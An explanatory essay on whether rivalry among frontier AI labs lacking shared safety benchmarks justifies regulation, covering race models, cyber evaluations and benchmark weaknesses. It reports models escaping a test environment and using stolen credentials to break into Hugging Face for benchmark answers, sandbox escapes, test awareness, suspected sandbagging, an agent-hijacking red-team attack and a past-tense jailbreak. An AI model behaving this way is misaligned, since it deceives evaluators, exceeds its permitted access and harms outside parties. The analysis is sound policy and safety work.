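# Does competition among AI labs without shared safety benchmarks justify regulatory friction?

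## What is the dispute about?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete to release stronger models, and each lab largely decides for itself how to test its models for danger. The dispute is over whether this justifies government rules that slow the labs down, cost them money or narrow what they may do. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.AI have narrowed the gap with them, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

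### What the labs compete for

AI labs compete most visibly for paying customers, who switch quickly. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. Then coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, became the biggest source of business, and Anthropic's sold better. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI offered discounts to undercut Anthropic, which helped double OpenAI's sales to businesses in one quarter. Anthropic still took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year before, according to the stock-market filing summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. Revenue comparisons somewhat favour Anthropic, because it counts the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

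The labs also need investors, since training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reported that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and that the company was worth $1.8 trillion after its debut. OpenAI had postponed its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited unfinished safety work, but Asianet Newsable noted that the decision came amid reports of OpenAI's revenue falling behind. Both explanations may be true, and an outsider can't easily weigh them.

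AI labs also compete for researchers, who carry knowledge with them when they move. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two of "gambling with our lives", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

Being first has a value of its own because a lab can use its best model to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named this as the main reason progress had sped up so sharply since the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. If it works as he expects, a small lead could grow into a large one, and a lab that fell behind would lose more than one quarter's sales.

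### How a model gets from training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in post-training, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Next, they turn the model into a product by adding parts such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content.

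Deployment comes next. A lab may deploy a model internally, using it within the company before releasing it or without releasing it at all. If the lab releases the model publicly, it may keep the model on its own computers and sell access, or publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers continue to monitor and update the models they control after release, but they cannot recall an open-weight model.

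Labs do much of their testing for danger shortly before release, when a rival's announcement puts the most pressure on them not to delay. Three terms describe what labs do at this point and what they tell the public about it. A safety benchmark is a fixed test of a dangerous ability, harmful behaviour or safeguard, scored so that people can compare models. One might count how many known software flaws a model exploits. A safety framework is a lab's own published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. In the version current at the end of 2025, OpenAI promises to halt development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a stated standard. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. If two labs share no benchmark, a reader can learn a good deal about each model from detailed frameworks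 and long system cards and still not be able to tell which model is more dangerous.

### Friction on development, release and use

Regulatory friction is any government requirement that takes up a developer's time, costs it money or limits its freedom of action in building, releasing or selling AI. The term is neutral and covers both a pointless form and an inspection that prevents a disaster.

Some regulatory friction affects AI development by limiting access to chips, since a developer with fewer chips trains smaller models or trains them later. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule under which data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a US licence before exporting advanced AI chips from American manufacturers to customers. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*,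 the rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from getting access to American-designed computing power abroad.

Friction on release limits who can access a finished model, without restricting its training. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a few weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

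A rule on use applies to what people do with AI in a particular setting. South Korea's framework law on AI, for example, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. Under such a rule, the burden depends on what a product is for, and a lab can train and release as strong a model as it likes.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why it matters which AI systems a rule covers. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI was testing them on. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule on release would not have covered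 that prototype, and a rule on AI in hospitals or banks would not have covered either model. Rules on release may even encourage labs to keep their strongest systems for internal deployment. That would be displacement, which occurs when a constraint moves an activity to another place, product or user instead of reducing it.

### The argument for friction

The case for friction, so far as it rests on competition and missing benchmarks, consists of four claims:

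1. Competition makes each lab take more risk than it otherwise would.
2. Without shared safety benchmarks, nobody can compare that risk across labs or check it.
3. The labs cannot fix this themselves.
4. Government rules would reduce the danger, not just move it, at an acceptable cost.

The claim about competition concerns racing, which means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a lab would without rivals. A lab that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, with each round showing participants the others' reasoning. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that, if present practices continued, it would cause catastrophic harm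 within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. These numbers are the experts' beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Rivalry also does not always lead to racing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

Shared safety benchmarks could help outsiders measure the risks each lab takes. Buyers could then avoid careless labs, and investors could value them lower. At present, developers keep private much of what they know about problems during training and results on internal tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts coordinated safety evaluations first among its proposals, to make the evidence from different models comparable and open to review.

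In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the labs expressed doubt that the labs could fix the problem. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories cited intense competitive pressure, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if everyone held back, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. A limit or standard that binds every competing lab would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

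The argument depends most on the claim about government, since it is the only one of the four about the remedy. Saeri and colleagues found some support for it when they asked a panel of experts to suppose that society adopted "pragmatic mitigations". Under that assumption, competitive dynamics dropped out of the group of risks that the experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, though its estimated chance stayed above 5 per cent. But mitigations can include much besides government rules, and governments may lack the means to enforce the rules they write. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions but weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Firms can also relocate to avoid strict rules, and a slowdown in one country does not bind developers in another.

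The conclusion needs all four claims. If rivalry does not make labs less careful, a rule aimed at the race burdens developers for a harm the race is not causing. If outsiders can already compare and check the risk, customers and courts can act on what they know. If the labs can agree on standards and keep to them, society gets the benefit without new law. And if rules only push the danger elsewhere, or do more harm than they prevent, friction is the wrong response to a real problem. A person who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance and treats the four as independent should give the whole argument 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The claims are probably not independent. Evidence of fierce rivalry, for instance, makes both hasty testing and broken agreements more likely, which would raise the figure.

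If the argument from competition fails, other arguments for regulation can still hold. Many harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product, so even a lab without rivals might spend too little on preventing them.

### The argument against friction

Opponents of friction argue that engineers make complicated products safe by releasing a version, seeing how it fails in ordinary use, and correcting it. Tests before release cannot reveal every failure, because nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose system. Researchers have got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and developers find such gaps sooner when many people are using the model. Labs also have their own reasons to be careful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out that they face large product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

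On this view, regulators are poorly equipped to improve on that process because they know less than developers and work far more slowly. Legislation usually takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. For example, some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computation when a model answers, which such a threshold does not count. Even people who want the labs to change course can prefer to avoid agency regulation. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) urges the labs to stop racing toward self-improving AI and put their computing power into curing disease, and it favours agreements with the White House over years of rulemaking.

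Delay has drawbacks too. If AI can speed up the discovery of treatments, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. Amodei, who wants the labs to slow down, accepts this and feels it personally, because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Slower progress would also mean slower growth, and Axios estimated that a third of American wealth depends on shares tied to AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that if democracies slow down by more than their present lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Sacks also suspected that established labs want rules that newer rivals will struggle to meet.

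Both sides accept that developers know much more than governments. Opponents of regulatory friction infer that governments will write bad rules, while supporters infer that nobody should take the developers' word. Both also expect mistakes, but they disagree more deeply about how far it is safe to rely on correcting them after release. A lab can patch a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it cannot take back an open-weight model that turns out to help people make weapons. How much friction is justified therefore depends a good deal on how many of the serious dangers cannot be corrected after release, and evidence on new risks tends to arrive slowly. Governments that act early may do harm, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma."

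### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each lab, then moving to common standards and finally international agreements. By that evening his direct competitors Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. President Trump rejected the call the next day. He said some "guardrails" were possible, but told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks,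 rejects call to slow development*. A day later he called the executives' warnings a hoax. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. At the end of the month six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump's position had not softened by 19 November. Only days after his own Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips, he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" of the technology.

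## Do the labs really lack shared safety benchmarks?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use some of the same safety benchmarks, but they have no common way of running them and no common result that obliges them to act. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because in the autumn of 2026 all three labs published scores for hacking ability, and outside testers examined several of their models.

### How three labs test for hacking ability

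OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card includes an in-house test built on flaws in Google's Chrome browser and in V8, the engine that runs web code inside Chrome, that had become public only between June and August. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra got the target computer to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for September's GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

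Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Its CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 published software flaws a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Three outside bodies tested the underlying model before release: the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the non-profit evaluator METR, and Frontier Design.

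Google described Gemini 4 Argon in a 14-page model card and the separate 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers Google's own cyber assessment, external cyber testing and the methods for drawing out the model's full ability. The extra pages didn't always help readers. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that readers had no way to tell what some scores meant. He also noticed that Google switched its comparison between two older Gemini models, so that Argon came out ahead every time.

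Each lab has also defined its own level of hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its definition before releasing GPT-6 Astra. That definition mentions zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic's definition appears in the system card that thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and Google's appears in the Argon report.

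| Lab and model | Level | Lab's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | "Critical": develops working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Reached |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | "Tier 2": runs cyber operations completely on its own, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to keep its access | Not reached |
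| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | "Cyber Uplift Level 1": could give significant help to people attempting high-impact attacks | Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching it |

The verdicts differ more than the models seem to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, points out that GPT-6.2 Astra scored level with Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch. General capability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, but the definitions alone could explain the different verdicts. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help. To meet Anthropic's, it would also have to run the entire operation and keep its access as defenders respond. Google's definition concerns the help that a human attacker gets, so a model could meet it without being able to act alone.

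The labs took similar precautions despite their different verdicts. OpenAI tightened its default limits on risky requests and kept looser settings for a small group of approved users. Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit writing in Fable and offers Mythos mainly to organisations it has vetted. Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Carbon, a later cybersecurity and coding model, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*. So far, the lack of a common trigger has not made any of these labs much less cautious than the others in cybersecurity.

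Each lab still decides for itself when the next step is due. Reviewing the Mythos card, thezvi asked what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about Tier 2, and where the threshold would be next time. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" to establish. A skill that is advanced today may be routine defensive practice later, and the same skill serves both attackers and defenders.

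A numerical threshold still requires judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research itself, and the company stated that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its rate of progress. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, though this estimate was for a newer internal model. thezvi argued that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling on that evidence. The day after the release, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

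### Why scores on the same test may not be comparable

ExploitGym, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, is the closest the three labs have to a common cyber test. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, solving 341 of 869 tasks. Several choices by the tester can produce gaps this large even between models of equal ability, so these scores alone don't show that Google's model is the most dangerous of the three.

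The tester first decides whether to examine a bare model or a finished product. Google ran Carbon without guardrails, and a model that refuses half the tasks will score lower however skilled it is. The same choice affects tests of safeguards. BioTIER, a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio, measures whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests while still answering harmless ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts. The best systems refuse more than 90 per cent by combining the model's own training with filters around it. A score from a model tested without its filters is a poor guide to the product that customers will use.

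Instructions, tools and starting conditions also affect results. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. AISI found and disclosed the error. If another laboratory had run the same simulation with the correct set-up, its model might have appeared weaker.

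Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's ability. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. One lab could accurately report 30 per cent and another 83 per cent for the same model. Longer runs, better tools and more skilled prompting also raise scores. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes AISI's warning that its results show only the minimum the models can do.

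The tested model may differ from the one released to the public. METR examined an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. Such differences are hard to avoid when testing comes before release, because developers keep adjusting a model right up to release.

Finally, someone has to decide which tasks count. Some of ExploitGym's 869 tasks have no solution. If a lab excluded 65 unsolvable tasks, the score of a model that solved 341 tasks would rise from 39.2 per cent to 42.4 per cent, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. These choices need not be dishonest, but a lab benefits from a high ExploitGym score if it sells a security product and from a low one if it is close to its own danger threshold.

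### What outside comparisons have found

Most outside comparisons are based on what the labs promise and publish, because outsiders can read documents more easily than they can test models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has independent experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, got a D or a D−. The grades cover matters such as governance and information sharing as well as testing, so they do not measure how dangerous a company's models are.

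The evidence behind the index is more useful here. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations by Anthropic of Claude 4 Opus, reported in great detail and with human and AI performance for comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, and DeepSeek had published nothing on these dangers for its R1 model. In November the Future of Life Institute recorded cyber tests that differed widely in design. One developer used eight challenges to measure four skills, including reconnaissance and avoiding detection, while another built its challenges from exercises in imagining possible attacks. This is good evidence that reporting is uneven, but it doesn't show which model was more dangerous, since a lab might test a harmless model thoroughly or say nothing about a risky one.

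METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Most name dangerous abilities to watch for, usually in biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and tie them to security measures and limits on deployment. The labs therefore agree a good deal on the outline of a framework, but differ on how to measure an ability and how much of it is too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

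In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own in-house tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. In OpenAI's tests of how often models made up facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

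The exercise showed that competitors can cooperate on testing without handing over their models' parameters, but it did not produce a ranking. Each company knew its own models far better than its rival's, so neither could be sure of drawing out the worst behaviour of both equally well. The result on made-up facts also depends on a value judgement about how many unanswered questions are as bad as one false answer. A common benchmark would build that judgement into its scoring.

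### Would a shared benchmark measure safety?

Many tests that developers have called safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues showed this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored dozens of language models on general capability, using ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely the models' safety benchmark results followed those scores. Many followed them closely, including results on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A lab could therefore raise its "safety" score by training a larger model, and claim progress without having done any safety work.

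Some later benchmarks tried to separate the two. MASK, which several of the same researchers published in 2025, asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, so that lies can be told apart from mistakes. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The criticism also applies less to tests such as ExploitGym, where scores are supposed to rise with capability because the ability being tested is itself the danger. It would be a mistake to treat a low score on those tests as proof of good safeguards.

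Models also outgrow tests quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, and thezvi judged that Mythos 5.2 had essentially saturated it as well. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer distinguish between them. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. A benchmark written into law could become useless before the law took effect.

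Developers can also train to a test, deliberately or not. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they may end up in the training data, and a model can then score well from memory. OpenAI makes this less likely by testing on browser flaws from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's collection of 1,829 published flaws is far larger, but a model may have been trained on descriptions of some of the older ones. A lab can also adjust its training until the model does well on a familiar test and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to specify which alignment tests it had built after training. It added that seeing no failures in those tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

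A model may even cheat on a benchmark. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were looking for the answers to one. Anthropic wrote in its September system card that recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations had made it less certain about alignment. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

The hardest problem to fix is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

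This makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. In most scenarios, a model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Training may have made Mythos 5.2 behave much better, or the model may have noticed more often that it was being tested. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic thinks such suspicions make real-world behaviour harder to predict. To compensate, Anthropic also monitors models during training, reviews records of their internal use and studies their inner workings. Models might recognise a single public benchmark more easily than most tests, because people would discuss it widely online and later models would learn from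 those discussions.

### The case for keeping different tests

Different tests can catch different faults. thezvi read OpenAI's own biological tests as showing very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found that the new model was better in some respects and worse in others, and two leading experts thought its ideas for biological threats were weak overall. OpenAI's results alone would not have revealed this disagreement. thezvi suspected that the model had detected some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The tests may also have measured different skills.

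The cyber test results also conflicted. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than its predecessor on OpenAI's browser-flaw test but showed no improvement on Irregular's tests. Both findings may be correct, because exploiting a known browser flaw is a different task from defeating a well-defended target.

Outside experts who choose their own methods can also find dangers that no fixed test contains. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web, for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computers the agent could access and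 impersonate the user on other websites. A benchmark of known attacks would probably have missed that combination.

Suppose two tests each miss 20 per cent of serious faults. If their misses are independent, a serious fault has a 4 per cent chance of being missed by both. If both miss the same faults, the chance stays at 20 per cent. When every lab relies on the same test, every lab misses the same faults, but if the labs use only separate tests, nobody can compare their scores.

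The two approaches can work together. One outside body could give every lab's models the same tests under the same conditions, keeping some tasks secret and replacing them often, while other testers look for what the common tests miss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they want outside scrutiny before release, though they disagree about who should be in charge of it. AISI already tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, under agreements that are voluntary at least in OpenAI's case. If governments impose any requirement, making labs admit the same examiners and disclose test conditions would do more to make results comparable than making them use one named benchmark.

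## Why would competition make a lab less careful?

A lab can take safety seriously and still run more risk than it would like, because a rival may overtake it if it waits. Economists and philosophers have studied when this happens by modeling a simplified race mathematically and working out what rational competitors would do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model that later authors have extended and disputed.

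### A race to be first

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. At a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

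A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, abilities range evenly from 0 to μ, and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All the teams then settle on the same safety level, s, for the following reasons:

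1. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ.
2. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than watching an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is d × se/μ.
3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by d. The expected loss is d/n.
4. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

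At that level, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If all the teams became more careful by the same amount, every team would be better off, because its odds of winning would stay the same and a disaster would be less likely, but no team can bring this about by itself.

In the formula, safety falls as the number of teams or the hostility between them rises. It improves as μ rises, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race when teams differ greatly in ability.

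Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, meaning ability can vary twice as much as safety, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
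| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The three researchers were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of their own and each other's abilities adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it loses little by lowering its safety level. When all abilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it must lower its safety level enough that the runner-up doesn't find it worthwhile to compete. It must lower it further when the runner-up is closer in ability.

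Adding teams can make the race safer in the special case where ability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

The finding about knowledge depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead allowed for luck. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology. The states compete less if they learn that they are far apart in ability, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, so it is usually safer for both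 states to know each other's abilities than for each to know only its own.

Shared safety benchmarks would inform the labs about each other as well as informing the public. Comparable scores could make a race worse if the labs are nearly level and a small lead decides the outcome. In other circumstances, they might help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to hold back together. The theory therefore gives no general reason to keep test results secret.

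### What a month's delay costs a lab

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only one team gets to use its AI. But today's labs release one model after another, and a lab that comes second can still earn billions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a race in which arriving early helps a lab but does not settle who leads. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

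Each lab in Gan's model divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, so a lab chooses only how to split the rest between capability research and customers, and being less careful means developing capabilities faster.

Speed is dangerous because safety knowledge takes time to build up. Gan measures danger by the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge lowers both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A slower lab is therefore better prepared when it reaches each level, but delay reduces the total danger only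 if the better preparation outweighs the extra months of exposure.

The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards. At 1 per cent a month, it reaches 0.12 after a year, which corresponds to an 11 per cent probability of catastrophe. The probability is always slightly lower than the cumulative hazard when the danger is small, and the gap widens as the danger grows.

In Gan's model of three labs, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership. Each month of lead over a rival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before its two rivals, who arrive at the same time, has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three arrive together.

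Arriving early can help a lab in ways besides giving it a better model for building the next one. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that a lab with more users collects more data for improving its model. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI system that has learned their habits and become part of their work.

If one of Gan's three labs arrives a month later, it loses value in two ways. First, its expected value falls by the monthly discount rate, r, which is 0.25 per cent. Second, its chance of winning the prize falls. The sensitivity of the prize to arrival time, k, is 7.5 per cent a month, so when the three labs are level, a month's delay reduces one lab's chance by 7.5% × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize makes up half of the industry's value (p = 0.5), so it is worth 1.5 times as much as an average lab. Losing 1.7 points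 of it reduces the lab's value by another 2.5 per cent, for a total loss of 2.75 per cent.

In return, the lab is less likely to lose everything. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if all three labs delayed by a month. One lab that delays alone achieves only a third of V. It therefore waits only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, or in other words if V is at least 8.25 per cent. For any number of labs, N, the condition is:

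V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

With Gan's figures, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, which again comes to 8.25%, or about 8.3%.

Now suppose a common rule delays all three labs by a month. They still arrive together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. Each lab loses 0.25 per cent by waiting and gets the full benefit of V. The labs would jointly accept the delay if V were only 0.25 per cent, a threshold 33 times lower.

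If the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, lowering cumulative hazard by 8.25 per cent reduces that chance to about 73 per cent, while lowering it by 0.25 per cent reduces the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Three labs acting together would wait a month for the smaller reduction, but three racing labs would wait that long only for at least the larger one.

### How far apart are racing and a common rule?

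Gan calculated what the labs would do in several situations. In these calculations, the common rule sets the research share at the level that maximises the labs' combined value.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
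| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
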